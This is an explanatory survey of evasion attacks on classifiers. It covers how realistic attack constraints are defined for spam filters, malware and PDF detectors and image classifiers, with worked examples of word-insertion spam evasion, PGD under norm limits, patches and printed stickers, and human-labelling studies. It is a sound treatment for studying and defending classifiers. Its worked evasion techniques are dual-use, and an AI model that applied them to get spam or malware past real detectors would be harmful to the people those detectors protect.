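# Constraints on adversarial changes: how attacks on spam filters, malware detectors and image classifiers are kept realistic

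## What an attacker may change, and why the answer decides how robust a classifier looks

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. An email filter separates spam from ordinary mail, a malware detector separates harmful programs from harmless ones, and an image classifier names the object in a photograph. Engineers usually train a classifier on examples whose categories they already know, then run it on new inputs. An evasion attack changes one of these new inputs so that the trained classifier misclassifies it. For example, a spammer might add a few words typical of office correspondence to an advert so that the filter classifies it as ordinary mail.

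The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) credits Dalvi and colleagues, and Lowd and Meek, with showing in 2004 that such attacks work against simple spam filters. About ten years later, Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too faint for a person to notice could make an image classifier name the wrong object. *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's (2017) history of the field, points out that these two lines of work began with different aims. People who studied spam and malware wanted to know whether a criminal could get past a detector. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand what neural networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change that would flip a label, and were surprised at how small it was. This difference probably led to some of the later disagreement about realistic attacks.

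Anyone who tests a classifier against evasion has to decide which changes to allow, and that decision has a large effect on the result. A spam filter hasn't failed if it lets through a message that the spammer rewrote as a genuine invitation to lunch, because the message is no longer spam. But a test that allows only one altered letter is not much use, since spammers can alter as many as they like.

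### From emails, programs and images to numbers

Classifiers read lists of numbers, called features, which a procedure called the feature mapping computes from a real object such as an email or a program. For an email, the mapping can assign each word in a fixed dictionary a 1 if it occurs in the message and a 0 if it does not. For a program, it can do the same for each operating-system function, depending on whether the code calls it. For a photograph, the features can simply be the pixel values, each between 0 and 255, so almost no computation is needed. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, write the mapping as a function $\varphi$ from the problem space (the real objects) to the feature space (the lists of numbers).

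Computing an object's features is easy, but constructing an object from a set of features is often hard, and this causes much of the difficulty in keeping attacks realistic. Changing a few pixel values within their range produces another image. But a list of the dictionary words in an email doesn't determine the email, since the same words in a different order give the same list. Changing a 1 to a 0 in a program's features doesn't show how to rewrite the program so that it still runs.

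An attack that changes a classifier's features directly can produce a combination of values that no real input has. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017), a study of detectors for malicious PDF files, gives the example of an attack that switches on the feature for an extra object in the file while lowering the feature for file size. Adding an object, with no other change, makes a file bigger, so there may be no file with the values that fooled the detector.

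### The feasibility set

Write $x$ for the original input, $y$ for its correct label, and $f(\varphi(x))$ for the label that the classifier assigns. The feasibility set $F(x)$ contains all the changed versions of $x$ that, on the tester's assumption, the attacker is able and willing to produce. An evasion attack is then a search:

$$\text{find } x' \in F(x) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(\varphi(x')) \neq y.$$

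The difference between $x$ and $x'$ is the perturbation. The set $F(x)$ can be tiny. *Adversarial classification*, a 2018 paper on spam detection, works through a case in which $F(x)$ contains the original message and every version with one extra dictionary word. Many papers define $F$ on lists of features instead of real objects, which removes $\varphi$ from the formula and makes the search much easier.

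An attacker may want more than a bare crossing of the line. Most detectors compute a score and compare it with a threshold, and Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, note that a small adjustment of the threshold stops any input that only just got under it. Their attacker therefore looks for the member of $F(x)$ with the lowest score:

$$\min_{x' \in F(x)} g(\varphi(x')),$$

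where $g$ is the score and a low value means "legitimate". Szegedy and colleagues searched the other way round, for the smallest perturbation that changes the label at all. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that attacks ought to be minimal in this sense. The smallest change is informative about how sensitive a classifier is, but an attacker who has room to change more will usually use it.

The attacker may know everything about the classifier (the white-box setting, which NIST describes as a test against worst-case adversaries) or may only be able to submit inputs and read the outputs (the black-box setting). The attacker's knowledge affects how quickly the search finds something in $F(x)$ but does not change $F(x)$ itself.

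Researchers report the outcome with two numbers. Robust accuracy, as Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, define it, is the share of attacked inputs that the classifier still labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of attempted inputs for which the attack finds a misclassified version. Suppose a filter catches 95 of 100 spam messages, and an attacker who works on those 95 gets 57 of them through. The attack success rate is 60 percent, and robust accuracy on the attacked messages is 40 percent. (Dividing by the whole test set would give 38 percent, since five messages got through without any help.)

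Both numbers depend on the feasibility set $F$. If one feasibility set contains another, every evasion in the smaller set is also in the larger one, so a perfect search of the larger set gives an equal or lower robust accuracy. Real searches miss some evasions, so a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure for that $F$. A robust accuracy can be interpreted only if its feasibility set is also reported.

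### Three demands on the changed input

If a test is to be informative about real attacks, there are three things one might ask of $x'$.

One is that it can exist. The PDF that gains an object and loses bytes fails here.

The changed object should also still serve the attacker. Malware that no longer runs is useless to the attacker even if it evades the detector. The size of a change is a poor guide to whether the malware still works. Tong and colleagues observe that an attacker can insert many instructions that do nothing, which is a large change in feature space but leaves the malicious function intact, whereas removing a single tag can break it. A change is semantically valid if the resulting object could exist and still does or says what the attacker needs.

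Escaping notice is a separate matter, and it depends on who is looking. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past an automatic copyright matcher. The fight must remain watchable. But the viewers are on the streamer's side, and they will put up with cropping or a thick border around the picture, so the change can be as obvious as the streamer likes. Compare their case of a hidden command to a voice assistant, played inside an innocent-sounding advert. Here the attacker can start from any sound at all, provided that a person in the room does not become suspicious. (Gilmer and colleagues admit that the case needs some help: the device must not read the command back aloud.)

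Even when an attacker needs to avoid suspicion, the input only has to look ordinary, which is a weaker requirement than looking unchanged. The person who opens a spam message, for example, has no earlier draft to compare it with. Yet much of the research on defending image classifiers assumes that the perturbation must be hard to see, and Gilmer and colleagues object that few of these papers describe an attacker who would need to hide the change.

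### A spam filter with six words

A small example shows how much a classifier's apparent robustness depends on the choice of $F$. A spam filter has weights for six words: +2.5 for "pills", +1.5 for "free", −1 for "meeting", −0.9 for "regards", −0.8 for "invoice" and −0.7 for "attached". It starts from a bias of −1, adds the weight of each of these words that appears in the message, and flags the message as spam if the total is above 0. An advert that contains "pills" and "free" scores −1 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 3.0, so the filter flags it.

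Suppose first that the attacker may add or delete any two words. Deleting "pills" lowers the score to 0.5. Any second change then gets the message past the filter: deleting "free" gives −1, and adding even the weakest of the office words, "attached", gives −0.2. If "pills" stays in, the best two changes are deleting "free" and adding "meeting", which leave the score at 0.5, still spam. A tester would record a successful attack, but none of the five messages that evade the filter would bring the spammer customers, because they no longer name the product on sale.

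Now suppose the attacker may add two words and delete none. The best two to add are "meeting" and "regards", which lower the score to 3.0 − 1.9 = 1.1. The filter still flags the message, so the tester records the filter as robust.

Finally, suppose the attacker may add as many words as he likes. Adding three lowers the score to 0.3, which is not low enough. Adding all four lowers it to −0.4, and the advert gets through with "pills" and "free" still in it.

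| What the attacker may do | Messages in $F(x)$, with the original | Messages that evade | Evading messages that still contain "pills" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add or delete up to two words | 22 | 5 | 0 |
| Add up to two words | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Add any number of words | 16 | 1 | 1 |

All three rows use the same filter. Its robust accuracy on this one message is 0 percent in the first row, 100 percent in the second and 0 percent in the third, but the two zeros mean quite different things.

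The budget of two changes allows five messages that are useless to the spammer and excludes the one that would have worked. Changing the size of the budget doesn't help, because it limits only how many words change, and what matters to the spammer is which words they are. With one change, no message evades the filter. With four, the budget allows the intact advert, but also many messages that have lost "pills".

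Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017) ran this kind of test at full scale in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*. Their attacker knows the weights of a linear filter and may insert or obfuscate up to a fixed number of words. The best strategy is to go through the words by absolute weight, largest first, and switch each one if that lowers the score, until the limit is reached. In the six-word example, with a limit of two, the attacker switches "pills" and "free", which lowers the score to −1.

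But in their study, switching a word off represents obfuscating it, for example with a misspelling that a reader would recognise but the filter would not. That changes the verdict on the first row of the table. A message with "pills" deleted has the same features as one with "pills" misspelt, but only the misspelt one is still an advert. A tester who works only with feature lists cannot tell which message the attack has produced.

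The three researchers trained and tested eight filters on 20,000 emails from a public collection, using two learning methods and dictionaries of 1,000 to 20,000 words. The two methods performed very similarly when nobody was attacking. Once the attacker could change between 30 and 50 words, depending on the filter, all the test spam got through. But a count of changed words doesn't measure whether an email with fifty inserted or misspelt words would still sell anything. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) cites an older finding that only adding words, a fairly small number of easily identified ones, can let about half of the blocked spam through.

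The choice of $F$ also matters for defences. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) proposes classifiers whose weights cannot be negative, so that adding words never lowers the score. This is a complete defence against a spammer who can only add words. With the four negative weights in the example set to zero, the advert scores 3.0 however many office words the spammer adds. But misspelling "pills" and "free" still lowers its score to −1.

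### Where the limits might come from

Researchers have tried five ways of defining the feasibility set. Work on images mostly uses a norm ball, the set of all inputs within a fixed mathematical distance of the original, and assumes that a small enough change preserves the meaning. Spam researchers have tended to consider how much effort each change takes the sender, or how much less persuasive it makes the message. Where features depend on one another, as in records of network traffic, some researchers write down rules that hold for every real object and reject any attack that breaks one. Malware researchers can change the file itself and require that it still works. Pierazzi and colleagues also limit the available changes and require that the result look plausible to a human analyst and that the changes survive preprocessing. Gilmer and colleagues would base the limits on what the people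 who attack deployed systems want and can do.

These views differ on three questions. The first is whether invalid attacks make classifiers look weaker than they are, by counting evasions that no attacker could use, or stronger, by drawing attention away from the changes that attackers would make. The second is how well anyone can check validity, given that no general procedure can decide whether two programs do the same thing. The third is whether adversarial training, which means training a classifier on attacked inputs with their correct labels, protects against realistic attacks when the training attacks were unrealistic. If it does, training on unrealistic attacks would save a great deal of computing, because Dyrmishi and colleagues found that the realistic attacks in their study ran between 3.8 and 22,650 times slower.

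## Small pixel changes as a stand-in for unchanged meaning in images

A tester who attacks an image classifier needs to know the correct label of every image that the attack produces. Somebody labelled the original photograph "horse" after looking at it, but nobody has looked at the changed version, and an attack may go through dozens of versions of each of 10,000 test images. Image researchers mostly get round this with the norm ball, on the assumption that a small enough change leaves the label correct. With a limit $\varepsilon$ on the distance, the feasibility set is

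$$F(x) = \{\,x' : \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and every pixel value of } x' \text{ is valid}\,\}.$$

In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) describes norms, which measure the size of a change to an image, as convenient to program and to study. He judges them by how well they work for "propagating labels" from an image to its neighbours. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022) trace the use of norms to early attacks that made changes people could not see. They add that researchers now dispute whether norms are meaningful outside vision, or even within it.

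### Three ways to measure a change

*Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives the general formula for the distance between two images:

$$\|x'-x\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |x'_i - x_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 2$, the formula gives straight-line distance, called L2. As $p$ grows without limit, it approaches the largest change to any single value, called L-infinity. L0 is the number of values that differ.

Take an image of four grey pixels with the values 100, 150, 200 and 50, and three changed versions of it.

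| Changed image | Perturbation | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108, 142, 208, 42 | +8, −8, +8, −8 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| 116, 150, 200, 50 | +16, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 200, 150, 200, 50 | +100, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

An L-infinity limit of 8 allows only the first version, a faint change spread over the whole image. An L0 limit of 1 excludes that version and allows the other two, including the one with a glaring bright dot. An L2 limit of 16 allows the first and second versions.

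Papers usually divide pixel values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. The most studied case is an L-infinity limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs of ten kinds of thing, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.74, more than three times the usual L2 limit of 0.5 for the same photographs, so a change that counts as small under one norm can be too large under the other.

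### How projected gradient descent searches the ball

The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established as the reference attack. PGD needs the classifier's loss, a number that is high when the classifier gives the correct label little support, and the gradient of the loss, which shows whether slightly raising each pixel value would raise or lower the loss. With an L-infinity limit, PGD runs as follows.

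1. Add a random amount between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ to each pixel value of the original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by a fixed step $\alpha$, in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Project: if a value is now more than $\varepsilon$ from its original, set it to the nearest value that is within $\varepsilon$.
5. Clip: set anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 255 to 255.
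6. Go back to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

Steps 2 to 5 in one line are

$$x^{t+1} = \text{clip}\Big(\Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\text{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)\Big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ for the projection.

Suppose the original pixel values are 100, 150, 252 and 3, with $\varepsilon = 8$ and $\alpha = 2$, and that after some rounds they have become 107, 143, 254 and 1. Following the gradient, the next step raises the first and third values and lowers the second and fourth, giving 109, 141, 256 and −1. The first two values are now 9 away from their originals, so the projection sets them to 108 and 142. The last two are still within 8 of theirs, but pixel values must lie between 0 and 255, so clipping sets them to 255 and 0.

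Under an L2 limit, projection scales down the whole perturbation. If the perturbation has length 20 and the limit is 16, the attacker multiplies every change by 0.8. Some attacks don't clip at all. The Carlini-Wagner attack, for example, computes pixel values from other variables in a way that can only produce valid pixels, as Sheatsley and colleagues explain.

The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$. The basic iterative method takes repeated smaller steps from the original image, and PGD does the same from a random starting point. To check whether PGD was missing much higher losses, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of a handful of images. For each image, the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjecture that no gradient-based attack will do significantly better, although they acknowledge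 that the experiment can't rule out an isolated point with a much higher loss.

### What the ball makes possible

Pixels can vary independently, so clipping is all it takes to make sure that the changed image can exist. (Few other kinds of data are so obliging, and some researchers who work on them weight the norm by feature.)

The ball also gives training a precise target. Mądry and colleagues write adversarial training as

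$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner part is the attack, which searches for the perturbation $\delta$ with the highest loss. The outer part adjusts the classifier so that even this loss is low. If the true maximum is low enough for an image, no perturbation in the ball can change its label. PGD only estimates that maximum, so a failed attack doesn't prove that no such perturbation exists, but for some classifiers a mathematical proof can cover every point in the ball at once. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) discusses one such classifier for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The classifier's designers proved that its accuracy on the test digits stays at or above 87 percent under any change within an L-infinity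 distance of 0.4. It is hard to see how anyone could prove a similar result for "all images that a person would still read as a 7", because nobody can define that set mathematically.

A shared limit on pixel changes also makes defences easier to compare. *RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public leaderboard that runs the same attack, AutoAttack, on every entrant with the same limit. AutoAttack combines four attacks, including improved versions of PGD. In late 2020, four published defences for CIFAR-10 on the leaderboard had a robust accuracy below 2 percent. Without a shared feasibility set, it would have been much harder to tell them from the defences that worked.

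Results on this test have improved slowly. Mądry and colleagues reported 46 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2017. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 98 defended models for CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit, and the best has 75.28 percent robust accuracy. Its accuracy on unattacked images is 93.6 percent, compared with 99.5 percent for the best ordinary classifier. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, 30 defended models average 46.69 percent robust accuracy with a limit of only 4/255. The newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024, so a better model may exist outside the list.

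A single score at a single limit also leaves out a lot about a defence. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) varied the limit and found that nearly every defence changed rank. Under L2, 17 defences for CIFAR-10 moved by five places or more. They also point out that existing benchmarks leave out attacks that change only a few pixels, the kind L0 measures, and that a model can resist faint changes across the whole image and still be weak against such attacks.

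### Small changes that alter the correct label

All of this assumes that every image inside the ball keeps its correct label. Tramèr and colleagues looked for exceptions by reversing the usual evasion attack. They searched for small changes that alter people's answer but not the classifier's, which they call invariance attacks. One of their examples turns a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels.

Their automated attack takes a digit, say an 8, and searches the training set for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts to line the two up. It copies part of the difference onto the 8. The researchers made 100 examples this way for L0 and 100 for each of two L-infinity limits. One of them also edited 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An attack counted as a success if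 at least 70 percent of the people who saw the image agreed on a new digit.

The L0 attack succeeded on 55 percent of its images. With an L-infinity limit of 0.3, the automated attack succeeded on 21 percent and the hand edits on 26 percent. With a limit of 0.4, the rates rose to 37 and 88 percent. All of these images are within distance limits that are assumed to preserve meaning.

The classifier with the proof did badly here. It gave the original label to 96 of the 100 automated examples at 0.4, as expected from its guarantee, but its labels matched the human ones on only 63 percent of those examples and on 12 percent of the hand-made ones. The proof is correct, as Tramèr and colleagues say, but it guarantees a constant label over a region in which the correct label varies.

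On the successful L0 examples, an undefended network agreed with people 80 percent of the time, while five defended networks agreed with them only 27 to 58 percent of the time. (Some of these images lay outside the ball that a particular defence was built for, so that defence was not meant to cover them.) Defended networks can be expected to do worse because, for any given 3, some smallest change turns it into another digit. A limit below that size leaves out larger changes that are harmless to a reader but may still fool the classifier, while a limit above it means that any classifier that satisfies the test must give the wrong answer on at least one image. A distance that always agreed with human labels would remove this dilemma, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier, since anyone who had it could label each new image by its nearest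 labelled neighbour.

A limit of 0.4 lets each pixel change by 102 steps out of 255, nearly 13 times the CIFAR-10 allowance, but the problem also seems to occur at smaller limits. Tramèr and colleagues report that digit classifiers trained with limits below 0.1 were already more vulnerable to invariance attacks than an undefended classifier. Results on CIFAR-10 itself provide better evidence.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off near 90 percent robust accuracy, even with unlimited data and computing. To find out why, they examined the 2,629 images with which AutoAttack had fooled their best network, which had 73.71 percent robust accuracy. Three members of the team and GPT-4,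 a language model that can read images, labelled each one. An image counted as valid if two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. Some showed nothing recognisable. In 39 percent of the invalid images, the attack had made the image look to most of the people like another of the ten categories, and the network had chosen that same category.

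With the 727 images removed, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71 to 79.49 percent. The average person would score about 90 percent on the full set, assuming people correctly classify every image that the network does. Three raters from the research team are too few to establish these numbers precisely, and the photographs are so small that people sometimes misread the originals too. Still, people's accuracy was on average 25 percentage points lower on the attacked images than on the same images before the attack, a drop that is hard to explain by blurry photographs.

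Small pixel changes may also alter an image's true label more often as defences improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which images that fooled a robust network also fooled people more often than images that fooled an ordinary one. Changes that look like noise can fool a weak network, but fooling a strong one may require making the picture start to resemble something else. If so, the assumption that small pixel changes preserve an image's meaning was safer in 2017 than it is for today's top-ranked models.

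### A study with 399 people

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, had tested the same assumption with a larger and more independent group. They recruited 399 people online and ran a separate study for each norm. In each study, one group labelled unaltered images. Another labelled attacked images that fooled a network and that the researchers had tried to keep inconspicuous. A third labelled images at a comparable distance from the originals, but made to mislead people as well. Each participant labelled 25 images, choosing from ten categories, and saw only one version of each. This let the researchers compare the groups without asking anyone how similar two pictures looked, a question people may answer in many ways.

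| Norm and images | Distance from original | Correct on unaltered images | Correct on attacked images | Correct on images made to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, digits | 4 to 5 percent of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The L0 result is the starkest. A team member with a photo editor changed 4.48 percent of the pixels on average, slightly fewer than the automated attack had changed, and people almost never gave the original digit and were confident in their answers. The automated attack had left the digit intact at about the same distance.

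The CIFAR-10 rows need more care because the distances are large by current standards. A limit of 0.1 is about three times 8/255, and an L2 distance of 6 is twelve times the limit in the usual benchmark. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller limits might make it impossible to mislead people. They also stress that the third group's images show only what the distance limit permits, and that published attacks may well have stayed imperceptible for other reasons. So the study refutes the general claim that closeness in a norm preserves meaning. Bartoldson and colleagues have more direct evidence about the specific limit of 8/255, but from far fewer people.

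### Large changes that leave the label alone

A limit on the size of pixel changes also excludes some images whose meaning is unchanged. Sharif and colleagues give two examples from CIFAR-10, photographs of a dog and a horse that earlier researchers had rotated and shifted slightly. A network labelled the dog a cat and the horse a truck. To a person, each is obviously still the same picture, but at least 3,010 of its 3,072 pixel values differ from the original. The L2 distance is at least 15.83 out of a possible 55.43, and the L-infinity distance is at least 0.87 out of a possible 1.

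Enlarging the ball does not fix this. An L-infinity limit of 0.5 already lets the attacker set every pixel to the same mid-grey, whatever the photograph showed. A ball wide enough to include the rotated horse would therefore also include a blank grey square, which has no correct label.

Tramèr and colleagues also show that two changes of the same L2 size can affect an image's meaning differently. They replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, which changed the image by an L2 distance of 19, and then separately added random noise of the same L2 size to the original. A classifier should ignore the noise, which is imperceptible, but not the pineapple. The same problem can arise in any photograph with a small object in it, because covering the object changes few pixels.

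### The ball as a minimum requirement

Defenders of the norm ball mostly don't claim that it describes what attackers do. Mądry and colleagues call this kind of robustness a "stepping stone" and leave better measures of visual similarity to future research. *Critical Checkpoints for Evaluating Defence Models Against Adversarial Attack and Robustness* (2022) makes the usual argument that a defence which does badly against these attacks is much more likely to fail in real use. Asked on their site why the subject was still interesting in 2020, the RobustBench maintainers listed security as one of several uses, along with making networks easier to interpret and training image generators more stably.

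The reply holds under two conditions. The attacker must be able to set individual pixels, as someone who uploads an image file can, and the correct label must stay the same throughout the ball. The ball then lies inside the attacker's real feasibility set, so any failure in the ball is a failure against that attacker. Attackers who have to alter a physical object don't meet the first condition, since someone putting tape on a road sign can't darken one pixel by 3 percent. The second condition failed for about 7 percent of the test images in Bartoldson and colleagues' study. That is tolerable in a test meant to expose hopeless defences, but less so when comparing their network with the leader in Bunzel's list, because the two are 1.57 percentage points apart.

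Defenses that help a model pass this test also tend to make it less accurate on unattacked images. Bunzel compared defended CIFAR-10 models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found the defended models 7.59 percentage points less accurate on average. That is a lot of accuracy to lose for a minimum requirement if a system's attackers would rather rotate the picture.

### Patches, rotations, printed objects and human judges

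*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that networks hardened against L-infinity attacks remain vulnerable to small rotations and shifts. It also mentions attacks that are difficult even to specify mathematically, such as fake eyeglasses, stickers and 3D-printed objects. The full range of such objects is difficult to specify, but testers can define useful subsets of it.

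A patch attack replaces the limit on size with a limit on place. The tester picks a region, and the attacker may put any colours there and must leave every other pixel alone. If $m$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and $q$ is the pattern, the changed image is

$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot q.$$

The formula enforces the constraint, and clipping keeps the colours valid. A 5 × 5 pixel square covers about 2.4 percent of a CIFAR-10 photograph, and within it the L-infinity distance can reach its maximum. The label stays correct if the object remains visible around the patch, so the tester has to limit the patch's size and keep it off the object. The illegal boxing stream with a thick border has the same kind of feasibility set, except that the region that can change runs round the edge of the picture.

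Rotation and shift attacks limit how the image can change. The attacker chooses an angle and two distances, each from a permitted range, and a fixed procedure redraws the image, so every candidate is a real rotation and shift of the original. With angles up to 30 degrees either way in steps of two, and whole-pixel shifts of up to three in each direction, there are only 1,519 combinations, and a tester can try them all. The ranges must still be narrow enough to preserve the label, since half a turn makes a 6 into a 9. Tramèr and colleagues trained digit classifiers against small rotations and shifts combined with L-infinity noise. These classifiers agreed with people on the invariance examples more often than classifiers trained on noise alone, but those trained with large noise limits still agreed less often than an undefended network.

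In a colour shift, the attacker similarly applies one rule to the whole image, such as "more red, less blue", within set limits, so that all pixels of one colour change to the same new colour. This preserves outlines, but whether the label still applies depends on the task. A dog turned blue is still a dog, while turning a red traffic light green changes its meaning.

Printed eyeglass frames and road-sign stickers start as patches in the shape of a frame or a piece of tape, and then have to survive being real. A printer can't produce every colour that a screen can. The camera will see the object from various distances and angles, and in changing light. An attacker can deal with the colours by choosing only from those the printer reproduces, or by adding a penalty for the others. For the viewing conditions, the usual approach is to search for one pattern that works on average over many photographs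 or simulated views:

$$\max_{q}\ \mathbb{E}_{v}\big[L(\theta, v(x, q), y)\big],$$

where $v$ places the pattern on the object and renders one view of it. The last check is to print the thing and photograph it. Even a sticker that passes may work only on the researchers' own network, and whether it fools the sign reader of a car on sale is a matter for tests on that car.

Finally, a tester can drop the requirement that the image stay close to an original. Under the broadest definition that Tramèr and colleagues discuss, an attack is any image that the classifier labels differently than people would. The attacker may rotate or repaint an existing image, or start from scratch. People, rather than a norm, then judge what the image shows, and they must be free to answer "none of these", since a smear of colour has no correct label.

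Enforcing such a constraint requires a voting rule, and the choice of rule affects the count. With a 70 percent threshold, Tramèr and colleagues found that people agreed on a new digit for 55 of the 100 L0 images and on the original digit for 34, and reached no consensus on the other 11. A simple majority rule would have given some of those 11 a label. People are also too slow to judge every image in a search that evaluates thousands of candidates, so they usually judge only the final ones. An attacker may therefore spend days on images that the panel then rejects.

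An automatic measure would be quicker than asking people. Sharif and colleagues looked at structural similarity (SSIM), a score of image likeness on which 1 means identical. The slightly rotated horse scored 0.36 against its original. Two portraits that differed only in whose face they showed, Judi Dench's or Daniel Craig's, scored 0.95, while one of the portraits and a noisy copy of itself scored 0.87. Like the norms, SSIM can therefore rate images with the same meaning as different and images with different meanings as similar. Sharif and colleagues recommend that researchers run studies with people until a better measure is found. They caution that in their own study they asked people what a picture showed, not whether an airport guard would notice a disguise.

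## Spam filters: limiting changes by what they cost the sender

Nobody compares a spam message with an earlier draft, so researchers have often limited the attacker's changes by the work and lost sales they cause, rather than by their distance from the original. A changed message then belongs in the feasibility set if sending it leaves the spammer better off than letting the filter block the original.

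### A game with prices

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi and colleagues, 2004) models this idea as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter gains from labelling messages correctly and loses from mistakes, especially blocking legitimate mail. The spammer gains when spam gets through, but loses something with every change to a message. A 2018 paper with almost the same title, *Adversarial classification*, calls this approach pioneering.

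Let $W(x,x')$ be the total price of turning message $x$ into $x'$, which is the sum of the prices of the individual changes. Let $A(x)$ be the message that the spammer actually sends, and $U_A$ the value to the spammer of the filter's verdict on it. The spammer wants to maximise

$$\sum_{(x,y)} P(x,y)\,\big[\,U_A(f(A(x)),y) - W(x,A(x))\,\big],$$

where $P(x,y)$ is the probability of a message $x$ with correct label $y$. The spammer can change only spam, since other people write the legitimate mail.

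If $\Delta U$ is the difference in value between a delivered spam message and a blocked one, the feasibility set is

$$F(x) = \{\,x' : W(x,x') < \Delta U\,\}.$$

The spammer's best strategy is to send the message unchanged if the filter already passes it. Otherwise, the spammer finds the lowest-cost change that would get the message past the filter, and makes it only if that cost is below $\Delta U$.

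The six-word filter from earlier gives the advert with "pills" and "free" a score of 3.0, so the spammer has to lower the score by at least 3. Suppose adding a word costs 1, deleting "free" costs 6 because fewer readers will respond, and deleting "pills" costs 50 because hardly anyone will.

| Changes to the advert | New score | Cost at these prices | Cost if every change costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
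| Add all four office words | −0.4 | 4 | 4 |
| Delete "free", add "meeting" and "regards" | −0.4 | 8 | 3 |
| Delete "pills", add "attached" | −0.2 | 51 | 2 |

If a delivered message is worth 10, the spammer adds the four words and gains a net 6. If it is worth only 3, the spammer leaves the advert unchanged and the filter blocks it. The last column is for a tester who only counts changes. By that measure, the smallest evasion is one that removes the product's name.

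Finding the lowest-cost combination from thousands of words is a version of the knapsack problem, for which nobody knows a fast exact method. Dalvi and colleagues round the filter's weights so that dynamic programming, a standard technique, can find an answer as precise as the tester wants.

### How the filter can respond

Dalvi and colleagues tested the game on naive Bayes filters, which compare how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail and combine the evidence from all the words. They set the value of a delivered message at 20 and tried three sets of costs for changing it. In the first, the spammer could only add words, at a cost of 1 each. In the second, each added character cost 0.1, as if the cost of sending depended on length. In the third, the spammer could replace words with synonyms from WordNet, an electronic dictionary of related words, at a cost of 1 per replacement.

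One of the two test collections contained 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The table gives the results when the penalty for blocking a legitimate message was ten times the penalty for missing a spam message.

| What the spammer does | Spam that the ordinary filter misses, of 481 | Spam that the adjusted filter misses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not tested |
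| Adds words | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words, paying by length | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The adjusted filter asks which original messages a spammer could have started from. It calculates the probability of seeing a message $x'$ from a spammer as

$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x\,:\,A(x)=x'} P(x \mid \text{spam}).$$

An advert with just enough office words to get past the ordinary filter may be the lowest-cost disguise for many typical adverts, in which case the sum is large and the adjusted filter blocks the message. The adjusted filter blocked no legitimate messages in the two tests with added words and one in the synonym test, compared with two for the ordinary filter.

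These results are very good, but the simulated spammer is an easy opponent. The filter is given the spammer's exact costs, and the spammer doesn't know that the filter has changed. When Dalvi and colleagues ran the contest for many rounds, with spammers adding words to their messages, the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Spammers overused certain innocent words, so the filter stopped treating those words as signs of legitimate email. Spammers then dropped them, and the filter went back to treating them as innocent.

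Later models deal with part of this problem by treating the contest as a Stackelberg game, in which one side moves first and the other responds. A designer who moves first has to choose a filter that will still do well after the spammer makes the best reply to it.

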